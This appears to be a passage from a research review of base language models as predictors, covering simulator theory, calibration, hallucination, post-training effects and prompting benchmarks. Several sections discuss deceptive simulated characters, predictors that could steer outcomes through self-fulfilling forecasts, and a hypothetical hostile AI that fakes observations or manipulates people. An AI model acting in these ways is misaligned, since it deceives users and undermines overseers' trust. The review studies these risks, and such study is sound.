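This makes it possible to distinguish several kinds of false statement without attributing beliefs to the model. If a model is making things up, regenerating the reply many times will produce answers with widely different meanings. If it is writing as an honest character but its information is wrong, the answers will be similar. A model whose training ended before the 2022 football World Cup might consistently name France as the champions, as a well-informed person would have in 2018.

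A deceptive character may also give consistent answers, but it has to adapt its lies to its listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a base model prompted to act as a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. To play the part well, the model must lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage. An investigator can expose the deception by posing as each buyer in turn, but has to know which facts the character would want to hide.

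### *Simulators* and the prediction orthogonality thesis

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Simulators*, an essay published in 2022 under the name janus. In the 2010s, researchers who worried about advanced AI had mostly discussed a few imagined designs, which the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*. An agent pursues a goal without further instructions, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers questions. According to janus, OpenAI's GPT language models are trained only to predict text and fit none of these designs, although they can write as any of them.

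The essay calls such a model a simulator and the characters it writes simulacra. It likens their relation to that between the laws of physics and the things that obey them. When a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen. Another student might pass under the same laws. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model may reflect the character that the prompt evoked, and another prompt might evoke one who knows the answer.

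Strictly proper scoring rules are central to this account. In its strict sense, janus's "simulation objective" covers only models trained with a proper scoring rule to predict one step at a time. As such a model approaches the optimum, the text it generates becomes statistically indistinguishable from text from the source.

From this, janus derives the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model that aims at prediction can simulate agents that pursue any objectives with any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. The name refers to an older claim, the orthogonality thesis, that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. The new thesis adds the assumption that agents can in principle be predicted. A better predictor does not have to predict better agents, since predicting well includes predicting foolish agents and things without aims, such as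 weather.

If the thesis is right, a precise target for prediction puts almost no limit on the aims of the characters that a model might write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) write that the thesis "seems basically right" in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a long study of how people might safely use powerful predictors. But the thesis is about what a predictor can do, and how often a hostile character appears depends on the source and the prompt. In the example of the deceivers, the same optimal model lies 5% of the time after one prompt and 44% after another. The thesis also assumes, as janus acknowledges, that training has produced a network that actually predicts.

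### Whether a predictor has a reason to steer the world

*Simulators* argues against describing a base model as an agent whose one goal is to predict text well. Such an agent would try to make text easier to predict, improve itself, and resist being switched off, because all of these would help it to predict. Pretraining gives a network no incentive to do any of them, because log-loss scores each prediction directly rather than by its consequences. The training text is fixed in advance, and the network's outputs are never sampled during training, so they cannot affect what it has to predict next.

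The essay contrasts this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and is rewarded for fooling another. One GAN trained on anime characters drew them in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and since training judged only the images the network produced, avoiding hands was a good strategy. A network trained by log-loss on existing text can't avoid the difficult passages this way, because it must predict them too.

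This argument is strong, but it covers only pretraining. When developers train a model with rewards in post-training, they do sample its outputs and score them. The essay also notes that pretraining a transformer adjusts the computation at one position partly to help with predictions at later positions. This can train the network to prepare useful information internally, but still not to change the text.

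Hubinger and colleagues point out a more serious gap. A network's predictions never influenced its training text, so training neither rewarded nor penalised the network for taking such influence into account. Predicting with or without regard to that influence gives the same loss on historical data. The two methods differ only once people start to act on the predictions, and the theorem does not cover that case.

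Suppose that investors act on a model's forecast of a share price. If the model forecasts a 99% chance of a fall, they sell, and a fall becomes 99% likely. If it forecasts 50%, they do little, and the chance stays at 50%. Either forecast is correct once made, so the target is no longer unique. The expected loss is about 0.06 nats for the first forecast and 0.69 for the second. A model that accounted for its own influence and chose the forecast with the lower loss would therefore make a fall 99% likely. A strictly proper objective can reward a model for changing a probability in this way, even though it removes the incentive to misreport a fixed one.

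Nobody knows whether a network trained on past text would generalise in this way. Hubinger and colleagues present it as a danger to rule out rather than something they expect by default. They consider asking the model only about the past, or about imagined worlds in which nobody reads its answer, but find difficulties with each. For instance, other AI systems might be predicting the model's answer and acting on their predictions.

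### Objections to the word "simulation"

A critic in the comments on *Simulators* took a simulator to be something that works out what a system will do by stepping it forward in time, and objected that language models probably don't work like that. Suppose a web page shows a hash (a scrambled code computed from some text) followed by the original text. The writer computed the hash from the text, but a model reading left to right gets the hash first, and stepping through the writer's thoughts would be a hopeless way to recover the text. The critic also pointed out that language models know more than any living person, so no single human author could have produced everything they write.

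Defenders replied that the simulation is in the text. The string of tokens evolves, and the model supplies the rule for extending it. This doesn't imply anything about how the network computes each token. One commenter suggested distinguishing simulators that imitate a process's outputs from those that imitate its inner workings, and thought that base models were the first kind. This seems to be the best reading of the essay, and it fits with log-loss constraining only the probabilities a network outputs.

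On that reading, however, the thesis is only about outputs, so it doesn't support two conclusions that, according to the same critic, people had drawn from it. One was that language models could never exceed human performance. The other was that making them larger could only produce more faithful copies of people and so carried little risk.

The weaker version suggests a usable rule for base models, so the critic was too harsh in also complaining that it predicts almost nothing because it merely describes the training task. The rule is to work out what sort of process probably produced the prompt, and then ask what that process would write next. It fails when the continuation requires something beyond the model, such as factoring a very large number. But under this rule we would expect a base model to answer a foolish question as its likely author would, while if we pictured the model as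 an oracle, we would expect the truth.

### When prediction is harder than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which also uses the example of the hash, argues that predicting a writer can demand more ability than the writer has. A web page might list the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. Its author only had to multiply, but the predictor has to factor the product to give the right prime a high probability. If the author had put the primes first, the predictor would only have had to multiply too.

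Predicting ordinary writing can also be harder than producing it. Researchers learn their results by running an experiment, while a model has to predict them from the paper's methods section. A person may spend hours on a verse that a model must predict token by token, with limited computation for each token. Making an error takes no special skill, but predicting which error a person will make requires knowing both the right answer and the person's habits. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress, who may perfectly portray a character's mistakes without being equally prone to error herself.

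A character's apparent ability is poor evidence of the model's ability, because a model writing as a confused student may be able to solve the problem the student gets wrong. The training objective also keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability, because there is a great deal of text that no person could predict well.

Commenters on the essay accepted this last point but objected to others. Calling the training task prediction doesn't establish what the trained network is, though the essay's title seems to move from the first to the second. We also can't infer much about what a limited network will achieve from what a perfect score requires. Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't factor the product of two large primes, although the optimum requires it. The argument removes a supposed ceiling on ability without showing how far above it a given model will get.

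### Supplying text is not supplying facts

Hubinger and colleagues examine how far choosing the right prompt could go toward getting good conduct from a base model. They compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, from people writing on the internet to developers collecting and filtering the text. On this view, the model predicts what the camera would show next, given that it has already shown the words in the prompt.

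A prompt of this kind can specify what someone wrote, but not whether it was true. In the earlier example, suppose that 30% of deceivers announce that they are honest, while only 10% of other speakers do. If a user adds "I am an honest person" to the speaker's lines, the probability that the speaker is a deceiver rises from 5% to 14%, and the chance of a falsehood rises from 5.4% to about 11%. The line's literal meaning affects the prediction only through who tends to write it, so the line would have reduced the chance of a falsehood if honest speakers wrote it more often than deceivers.

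The most serious risk that Hubinger and colleagues describe arises from the same calculation. As more AI systems write text, a predictor must assign a higher probability to an AI having written a given passage. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by exceptional humans, while by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. A prompt that implies superhuman work can therefore lead a model to write what it predicts a superhuman AI would write, and that AI might be hostile.

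Suppose a user prompts a powerful predictor with an announcement that researchers have completely solved the problem of making AI safe within a year. The predictor initially assigns a probability of one in a million to people managing this, and one in 10,000 to the existence of a hidden, hostile AI that could and would fake such an announcement. An optimal predictor would then be about 99% confident that the hostile AI is responsible, and would write the "solution" as that AI would. These numbers are invented, but they show why the most ambitious requests are the most dangerous: the less likely people are to have done the work, the more likely a sinister explanation becomes.

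Hubinger and colleagues consider many remedies. A user could describe a world in which a disaster has halted chip production, or developers could remove AI-written text from the training data. None of these fully solves the problem, because a capable enough hidden AI could fake any observation that the prompt contains, or manipulate people into writing what it wants. They conclude that conditioning is safer when users ask only for work that people could plausibly have produced. They still regard conditioning as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models.

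How much this matters for actual base models is uncertain. The danger arises only if a model treats a prompt as evidence about the real world, including its future. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 texts with future dates, it seemed to write as a present-day author would, and they weakly believed that it treated such texts as fiction. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and had already received some post-training. One premise of the danger has also grown stronger since 2023, because developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens of synthetic text, so predictors are routinely trained to write as an AI would.

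### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

So far, the model's inferences have been correct given the text. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how even a perfect predictor's inferences can go wrong once it begins to act. In the paper's simplest case, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of what the expert opened and found, but the records leave out what the expert was told.

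The model is a flawless predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

When the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no information about where the prize is, so the software draws a box at random, say box 1. That choice enters the record, and the model again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In the notation of causal inference, the model uses P(prize | open) = 1, the probability of a prize given that the expert opened the box, when it should use P(prize | do(open)) = ½, the probability given that someone opened the box without knowing what was in it. The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the expert's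 action and its result.

They also simulated a gambler choosing among five slot machines for twenty rounds. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and picks it 60% of the time, picking each of the others 10% of the time. In three runs, the model treated its own past choices as if the expert had made them, and in two of these it settled mainly on a wrong machine. In three other runs, the model learned only from the payouts and was mostly choosing the best machine by the end.

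A single round shows why. Suppose each machine starts with a 20% chance of being the best, and the model happens to choose machine 3 and wins nothing. A correct calculation lowers machine 3's chance to about 8%. The deluded calculation also counts the choice as evidence. The expert is six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't, so machine 3's chance rises to 33%. Every further choice of machine 3 raises this estimate again, whether the model wins or loses.

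For a language model, the hidden cause can be anything the original writer knew but left out of the text. In medical notes, for example, doctors might write "the biopsy confirmed cancer" only after seeing the biopsy. If a model gives that sentence a probability of 30% and the software happens to draw it, the model will go on to write about treatment as confidently as a doctor who had seen the result. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives the example of a successful stock trader who relies on private information. In the records, the trader's choices are always profitable, so a model that imitates the trader without that information predicts a profit whatever it does.

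A related error can occur without a model reading its own output. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a system trained on recordings of driving may learn to brake because the dashboard brake light is on, since drivers tend to be braking when it is. A hazard on the road caused both the braking and the light.

Neither more data nor a more powerful network fixes self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the records contain every possible sequence of events, because the expert's hidden knowledge influenced all of them. Their solution is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden facts says what the right action would have been at each point. A fixed collection of text cannot provide such an expert. They warn that adding a model's own text to its training data can make the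 problem worse, because the next round of training would reinforce the delusions.

### When sampling is harmless

Sampling from the learned distribution creates no delusion when the text itself determines the hidden variable. If a random draw makes the narrator of a story a liar, then the narrator is a liar, because no narrator exists outside the story for the model to be wrong about. The object in a game of twenty questions is similar. Delusion is also a minor problem when the prompt contains the relevant facts. If the biopsy result is in the notes, the model's sentence about it adds no information. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible wherever observations are informative enough.

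Text that is free of delusion can still harm whoever reads it. Sampling preserves the source's frequencies only if the prompts also come from the source. In the earlier example, a perfect model that starts with no prompt produces falsehoods 5.4% of the time, the same rate as its source. If a user always supplies the boast, the same model produces falsehoods 44% of the time.

Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has any goals of its own, and think it is a mistake to treat a threatening reply as evidence of its true nature. But they warn that this is little comfort, because stories about machines that turn on people to protect themselves are common in the training text, and a suitable prompt will evoke such a character. If the software lets that character send email or move money, the result can be real harm, including financial loss, even if the model is only playing a role.

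## Measurement: how close trained models come to the best possible predictor

Most of the reasoning so far has concerned a perfect or nearly perfect predictor. Developers can measure a real model's log-loss to several decimal places, but they can't tell from this how close the model is to the optimum. Researchers have had to look for indirect tests, and the results depend on what they ask the model to predict.

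### Why nobody can read off the excess loss

A model's expected log-loss is the entropy of the text plus the excess loss, and a developer can measure only the sum. Subtracting the entropy gives the excess when the entropy is known, as it is for a fair coin, but nobody knows the entropy of human writing. If a model's loss is 2.0 nats per token, the entropy might be 1.9 nats and the excess 0.1, or the entropy might be 1.5 and the excess 0.5.

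Researchers often use a good model's log-loss as an estimate of the entropy of text. As Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) note in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, the loss is only an upper bound on the entropy, and the bound gets tighter as the model gets more accurate. Using that estimate to judge the same model's accuracy would be circular. Comparing two models is easier, because the entropy cancels if both predict the same text. If one model's loss is 0.1 nats per token lower than the other's, its excess over the entropy is lower by the same amount, though both models could still be far from the optimum.

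Checking a model's calibration doesn't require knowing the entropy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%, and likewise for every other forecast. The true probabilities are always calibrated, so a miscalibrated model is not at the optimum.

Passing a calibration test proves much less than failing one. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and one forecaster announces 30% every morning. A better forecaster correctly identifies half the days as having a 55% chance of rain and the other half as having a 5% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average log-loss of 0.61 nats and the better one 0.44. Similarly, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model that gives every string the same probability passes their calibration test, even though it has learned nothing about the language.

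### Calibration over meanings

Calibration is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, where the next token is the whole answer. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions and that the version trained with reinforcement learning was less so. Open-ended questions are harder because a model can word the same answer in many ways. If asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence that the answer is Paris.

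Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, get around this by sampling. They draw 50 answers to the same question using the model's unaltered probabilities, then group the answers by meaning. For maths, they mostly compare the final answers using simple rules. For other questions, they use a second language model to group the answers. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a confidence of 70%, the most common answer is right 70% of the time.

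The team ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets: grade-school maths problems, harder competition maths problems, trivia, and factual questions that an earlier team had selected for their difficulty. Each prompt began with five worked examples, which led the model to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a sentence, or, for maths, write out its reasoning before answering.

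Nearly all the base models that answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four datasets. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Three versions of a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters suggest why. The base version and a version fine-tuned on demonstrations were both trained with log-loss. They were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further on preferences between answers, using an objective that is not a proper score. So the loss of calibration seems to come from changing the objective rather than from post-training as such.

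Base models also became miscalibrated on maths when they reasoned before answering, but they were underconfident rather than overconfident. Their most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right, yet it made up well under 100% of the sampled answers.

Among base models that answered directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. A small model that gets few trivia questions right can be as well calibrated as a large one that gets most of them right. Good calibration is a more impressive finding about log-loss because it doesn't depend on scale, but for the same reason it can't be used to measure how far a model is from the optimum.

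### Why log-loss would produce calibration

Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Reducing its confidence to 60% on those questions, by moving probability away from the most common meaning, would lower its average loss on them by about 0.023 nats. This correction doesn't require knowing any of the answers. A model is locally loss-optimal if no correction from some specified set would lower its expected loss. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should remove this kind of miscalibration because correcting it is an easy way to lower the loss.

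They prove one part of this argument in full. For any way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated in the sense above if and only if no correction based only on its confidence would lower its expected loss. An approximate version also holds, so these corrections can lower a nearly calibrated model's expected loss only slightly. The result extends from log-loss to other proper losses.

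Two other steps are unproved. The first is the assumption that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the network to learn. Earlier work by Błasiok and others supports the weaker claim that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, the best network in a family of slightly larger ones has none of those corrections left to make. But real training doesn't search for the best network in a family.

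The second is the claim that the confidence corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before the wording is determined. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could make this adjustment if it had access to the running probability that the answer will end up in the largest group. They don't prove that training would find such a circuit. The theory also assumes that the model learned from the same distribution as the test questions, which is only roughly true of a model trained on the web.

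The account implies that a model should be calibrated when it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The team tested this by training small add-ons to make that prediction for five Qwen2.5 models in each of the three answer styles. Calibration was good where the add-on succeeded and poor where it failed. It failed mainly when the model reasoned first, because there was no answer to predict until the model had done the working. Fifteen cases from one model family on one dataset are modest support, but the mechanism explains why the same model can be calibrated on a problem when it answers at once and miscalibrated when it reasons.

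These tests compared models' answers with correct answers, and quiz text mostly contains correct answers too. When the training text differs from the truth, as with the popular myth in the earlier example, a model calibrated to the text is miscalibrated to the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say their theory allows models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

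### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Even if the training text contained no errors, a well-calibrated base model would still produce some falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023) first argued this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their result concerned arbitrary facts that a reader couldn't work out from the rest of the text, such as the birthdays of obscure people. Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that respond to prompts and can reply "I don't know".

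Their proof connects writing true statements to recognising them. Divide all plausible strings into V valid ones and E errors, and assume that the source produces only valid ones. Any model can serve as a classifier that accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Now test the classifier on a mixture in which half the strings come from the source and half are errors chosen at random. The theorem is

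error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted strings and the total that the source gives them.

The classifier can fail in two ways, and both lead to errors in the model's writing. If it accepts a false string, the model gives that string a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. If it rejects valid strings that the source often produces, a calibrated model must also put a lot of probability on rejected strings. When V is much smaller than E, the valid strings below the threshold can take up little of that probability, so most of it falls on errors.

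Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration. If δ is not zero, multiplying the model's probabilities for all the accepted strings by some common factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to one would lower the log-loss.

For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is tiny, and no classifier can recognise the right date for someone whose birthday it has never seen. The researchers estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which approximates the chance that the next item will be new by the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The exact bound subtracts terms that shrink as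 the data grows, and comes to about 18% with 100 million training examples and perfect calibration.

Calibration forces a model to guess, rather than express uncertainty, when the text it is predicting would state a fact. An obituary states a date, so a model that predicts obituaries well must predict that some date will follow. It spreads the probability over many dates, and the software then draws one. The resulting sentence sounds certain even if the model gave that date a probability of only 1 in 365.

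These errors indicate that the model falls short of the optimum. In this setting, the perfect predictor never makes a false statement, but learning it would take an impractical amount of text. More data should therefore reduce invented birthdays, but not myths that the source repeats.

The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to invent facts that appear several times in its training text, or to get arithmetic wrong. A model can also avoid errors by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then predict text badly. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain more sensibly. Kalai and colleagues think confident errors persist partly because of how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess always had the better expected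 score. They propose stating a penalty in the question. With one point for a right answer, minus nine for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% confident.

### Drift in long outputs

Rare items also cause trouble over longer stretches of writing. Cao and colleagues compare two quantities that anyone with access to a model can measure. One is its log-loss on human text. The other is its entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to each token of its own output. For a perfect predictor the two are equal, because its output has the same distribution as the human text. They call a model entropy calibrated if the two match, and a mismatch proves that the model is not at the optimum even though the entropy of human text is unknown. (As before, a match proves little. A model that gives each of 250,624 tokens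 the same probability scores 12.4 nats on both.)

The experiment covered 19 base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story (with its prompt) or a solution to a programming problem, and continued the text for up to 1,024 tokens. Log-loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising. Earlier work had linked this rise to growing incoherence.

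The usual explanation is that errors accumulate. A model predicts what follows human writing during pretraining, but in use it continues its own slightly odd text, which the training objective gives almost no weight. A bound from earlier work allows the gap between entropy and log-loss to grow with the square root of the number of tokens, even when the model's excess loss is small.

Larger models drift less, but the improvement is small for the two kinds of prose. Cao and colleagues found that calibration error there fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has about 11% less error. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the error. Newer model families improved somewhat faster than older ones, perhaps because their developers had changed the training data, but most of those developers have not published details of their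 data.

A toy model gives roughly these exponents. Suppose a model memorizes a sample of m training tokens and writes sensibly until it produces a token that appears only once in the sample, after which its output becomes nearly random. If the frequency of the kth most common token is proportional to 1/k^α, the chance of producing such a token falls as m^(1/α − 1). For the stories, α is about 1.1, so the chance hardly falls, because a larger sample keeps adding new rare tokens. For code, α is 1.5 and the predicted exponent is −0.33. Three datasets can't establish the relationship, and a real model's output doesn't become nearly random after every rare word, but the toy model explains why prose should improve more slowly than code.

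People get long, coherent text from language models by altering the predictions. The simplest method is to lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely tokens less likely. In the experiments, this reduced the entropy but raised the log-loss on human text. Instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow requests) had the same two effects, and left the largest models with too little entropy rather than too much. Both methods make the text steadier but lose some of the variety of human writing.

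The trade-off isn't mathematically necessary. Cao and colleagues describe a procedure that adjusts the probability of each possible next token according to how unpredictable the text after it would be. They prove that this corrects the entropy without raising the log-loss, if another model can learn to forecast that unpredictability. The procedure would need a separate forecaster for each token in the vocabulary at each position in the text, so nobody could use it as it stands.

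### How post-training changes the predictions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to show what the predictive objective contributed, because both start from the same network. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison using two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo. Versions trained on human preferences were consistently worse than their base models at predicting text, including the kind of chat data that post-training targets. The gap remained after the researchers trained both versions further on the text they had to predict.

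The preference-trained models were far better at predicting their own output. They gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with under 0.7 for the base models on theirs. In 100 answers to the same question, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 on average. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent needs this regularity because it can't plan a long answer without knowing roughly what it will write next. They propose a fundamental trade-off between acting and predicting, but their evidence comes from a few models that are now old.

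*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, while the base models spread their choices much more evenly. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that saw their probabilities and chose the best reply. The larger base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, compared with 21 to 50 points higher for its post-trained versions. In a game of hide and seek, where a player who hides at random wins about 86% of rounds, the larger base model won 76% and its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%.

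The pattern has exceptions. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, three of the larger post-trained models spread them more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repeats, which a truly random process would not do. In a small poetry contest, human judges rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics but never the most pleasant, and they preferred it overall on only one.

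The experiment shows that post-training narrows the output, but it doesn't show that base models are better predictors or how close their output is to the optimum. A perfect predictor of human text wouldn't necessarily produce a uniform spread of numbers, because people asked for a random number tend to pick 7. The base models also picked 7 most often, and their slight preference for it could be an accurate prediction.

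A test against actual human choices avoids this problem. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, had 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families predict 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games. The people bargained over money, negotiated prices, decided whether to trust a seller, or played simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma ten times in a row. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible moves, then measured how well these correlated with what people did. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the permitted moves or both models predicted poorly. They also tested one-shot games and choices between lotteries, which have no history of earlier rounds. The table shows how many pairs each version predicted better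 in.

| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the four kinds of repeated game, base models won 213 comparisons to 22. They still won about five to one when both models received identical prompts, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. However, base models needed a structured prompt to give usable answers.

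The reversal in the last two rows suggests that post-training did not simply damage the models' knowledge, since that should have made them worse everywhere. The same reversal appears within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 on the first round, and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to post-training shifting predictions towards what people approve of or what a textbook recommends. In one-shot games, people's choices are fairly close to the textbook solution, and the post-trained models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. After a few rounds, people start to reciprocate and retaliate, so the textbook solution predicts their choices less well.

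However, a model's probabilities could all be 20 points too high and still correlate perfectly with human choices. The wins therefore show that base models track variation in human behaviour better, but not that their probabilities are right.

Base models do less well at predicting survey answers. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution, and 0 means no better than giving every option the same probability. If people split 80 to 20 and a model predicts 70 to 30, the model scores 67. The best base model, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9, and the best model overall, the post-trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

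In 13 matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and on the most divisive questions the base models did better. This fits the narrowing that West and Potts found, since a model that concentrates its probability on one answer does well when most people give that answer.

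Hu and colleagues didn't test the two kinds of model in quite the same way, though. They read the base models' token probabilities directly, but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages, because this gave better results. A written estimate that 30% of people would choose an option is a forecast about people, and it may differ from the probability that the model itself would choose that option. A high score on written percentages therefore doesn't show that post-training preserved the model's next-token predictions. A base model's low score doesn't show that it predicts text badly either, because the percentages in a survey may not match how often each answer would follow the same question in a document.

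### Accurate predictions and bad conduct

These measurements suggest that log-loss removes errors that a network can easily correct, on kinds of text it has seen often, across model families and sizes. Other errors remain, since base models drift when they continue their own writing and only some of them match human choices closely. The predictions also change when the objective does, and training on preferences or rewards moves them in a consistent direction.

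Even if every base model had passed every test, the question of conduct would remain. In the earlier example, a calibrated model has to write falsehoods 44% of the time after the boast about gullible customers.

A model with good average calibration, like one with a good average loss, can still fail on rare prompts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question separately if it can tell the kinds apart and predict its own answers to each. But they checked this on maths and factual questions, not on prompts designed to bring out a hostile character.

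A model that predicts people better can behave worse. Shapira and colleagues attribute the base models' advantage to having learned conduct that people engage in but would not endorse, such as bluffing and retaliation. West and Potts suggest that the post-trained models' weakness at games of bluff might be good for safety, since unpredictable play is most useful in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. If someone sampled a base model's predictions to choose moves in a real negotiation, a more accurate model would retaliate about as often as people do.

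## Prompting studies: how base models behave under different prompts

A prompting study keeps the network fixed and changes only the text it continues. Any difference in the output then comes from the prompt or from chance in sampling. It is hard to tell an accurate response from a mistake, and this problem already arose in the first large studies.

### Popular falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* (2021), which some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They expected larger models to do worse, since a larger model learns more accurately which answers people tend to give. The smallest version of GPT-3, with 350 million parameters, answered 37% of the questions truthfully, compared with 20% for the largest, with 175 billion, and 94% for a person. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered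 that mirrors reflect light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counted "no comment" and irrelevant truths as truthful. Small models gave many such answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 14% to 18%, so the largest model made more true claims as well as more false ones. Two other results are better evidence that the models were imitating human error. Larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasive answers were not possible, but they did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia.

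The researchers also varied the text that came before the question. The default was a set of unrelated trivia questions with answers, and two of the alternatives encouraged the model to be more truthful or less. These are the results for the largest GPT-3:

| Text before the question | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default trivia | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Chat | 47.5% | 75.0% | 23.3% |
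| Helpful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Harmful | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The same model was more than four times as truthful with the helpful prompt as with the harmful one. Compared with the default prompt, though, the helpful prompt mostly replaced false answers with non-committal ones. The software always chose the most probable token, so it could produce a myth every time even if the model gave it only slightly more probability than the truth. These scores therefore can't show whether the model's probabilities matched its training text.

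Later results were less consistent. Lin and colleagues report that three newer models improved slightly at their largest sizes, although one of them, from Anthropic, again got worse with size without the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt that its developers had trained into it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same questions and found that post-training changed accuracy by up to 17 percentage points, compared with a few points on three other datasets. However, the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so recent training text probably contains them, and a new base model may score well only because it has seen the answers.

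### Toxic continuations

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models the first halves of 100,000 sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. An automated classifier estimated whether each prompt and continuation was toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the others.

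The 50% figure may be less alarming than it sounds. A prompt that leads to toxic text in only 2.7% of tries has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 25 tries. The researchers also took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, so toxic sentences were far more common in their sample than on the web. If a toxic sentence has a clean first half, the offensive part is probably in the second half, so many of the "clean" prompts came from sentences that a person had finished offensively.

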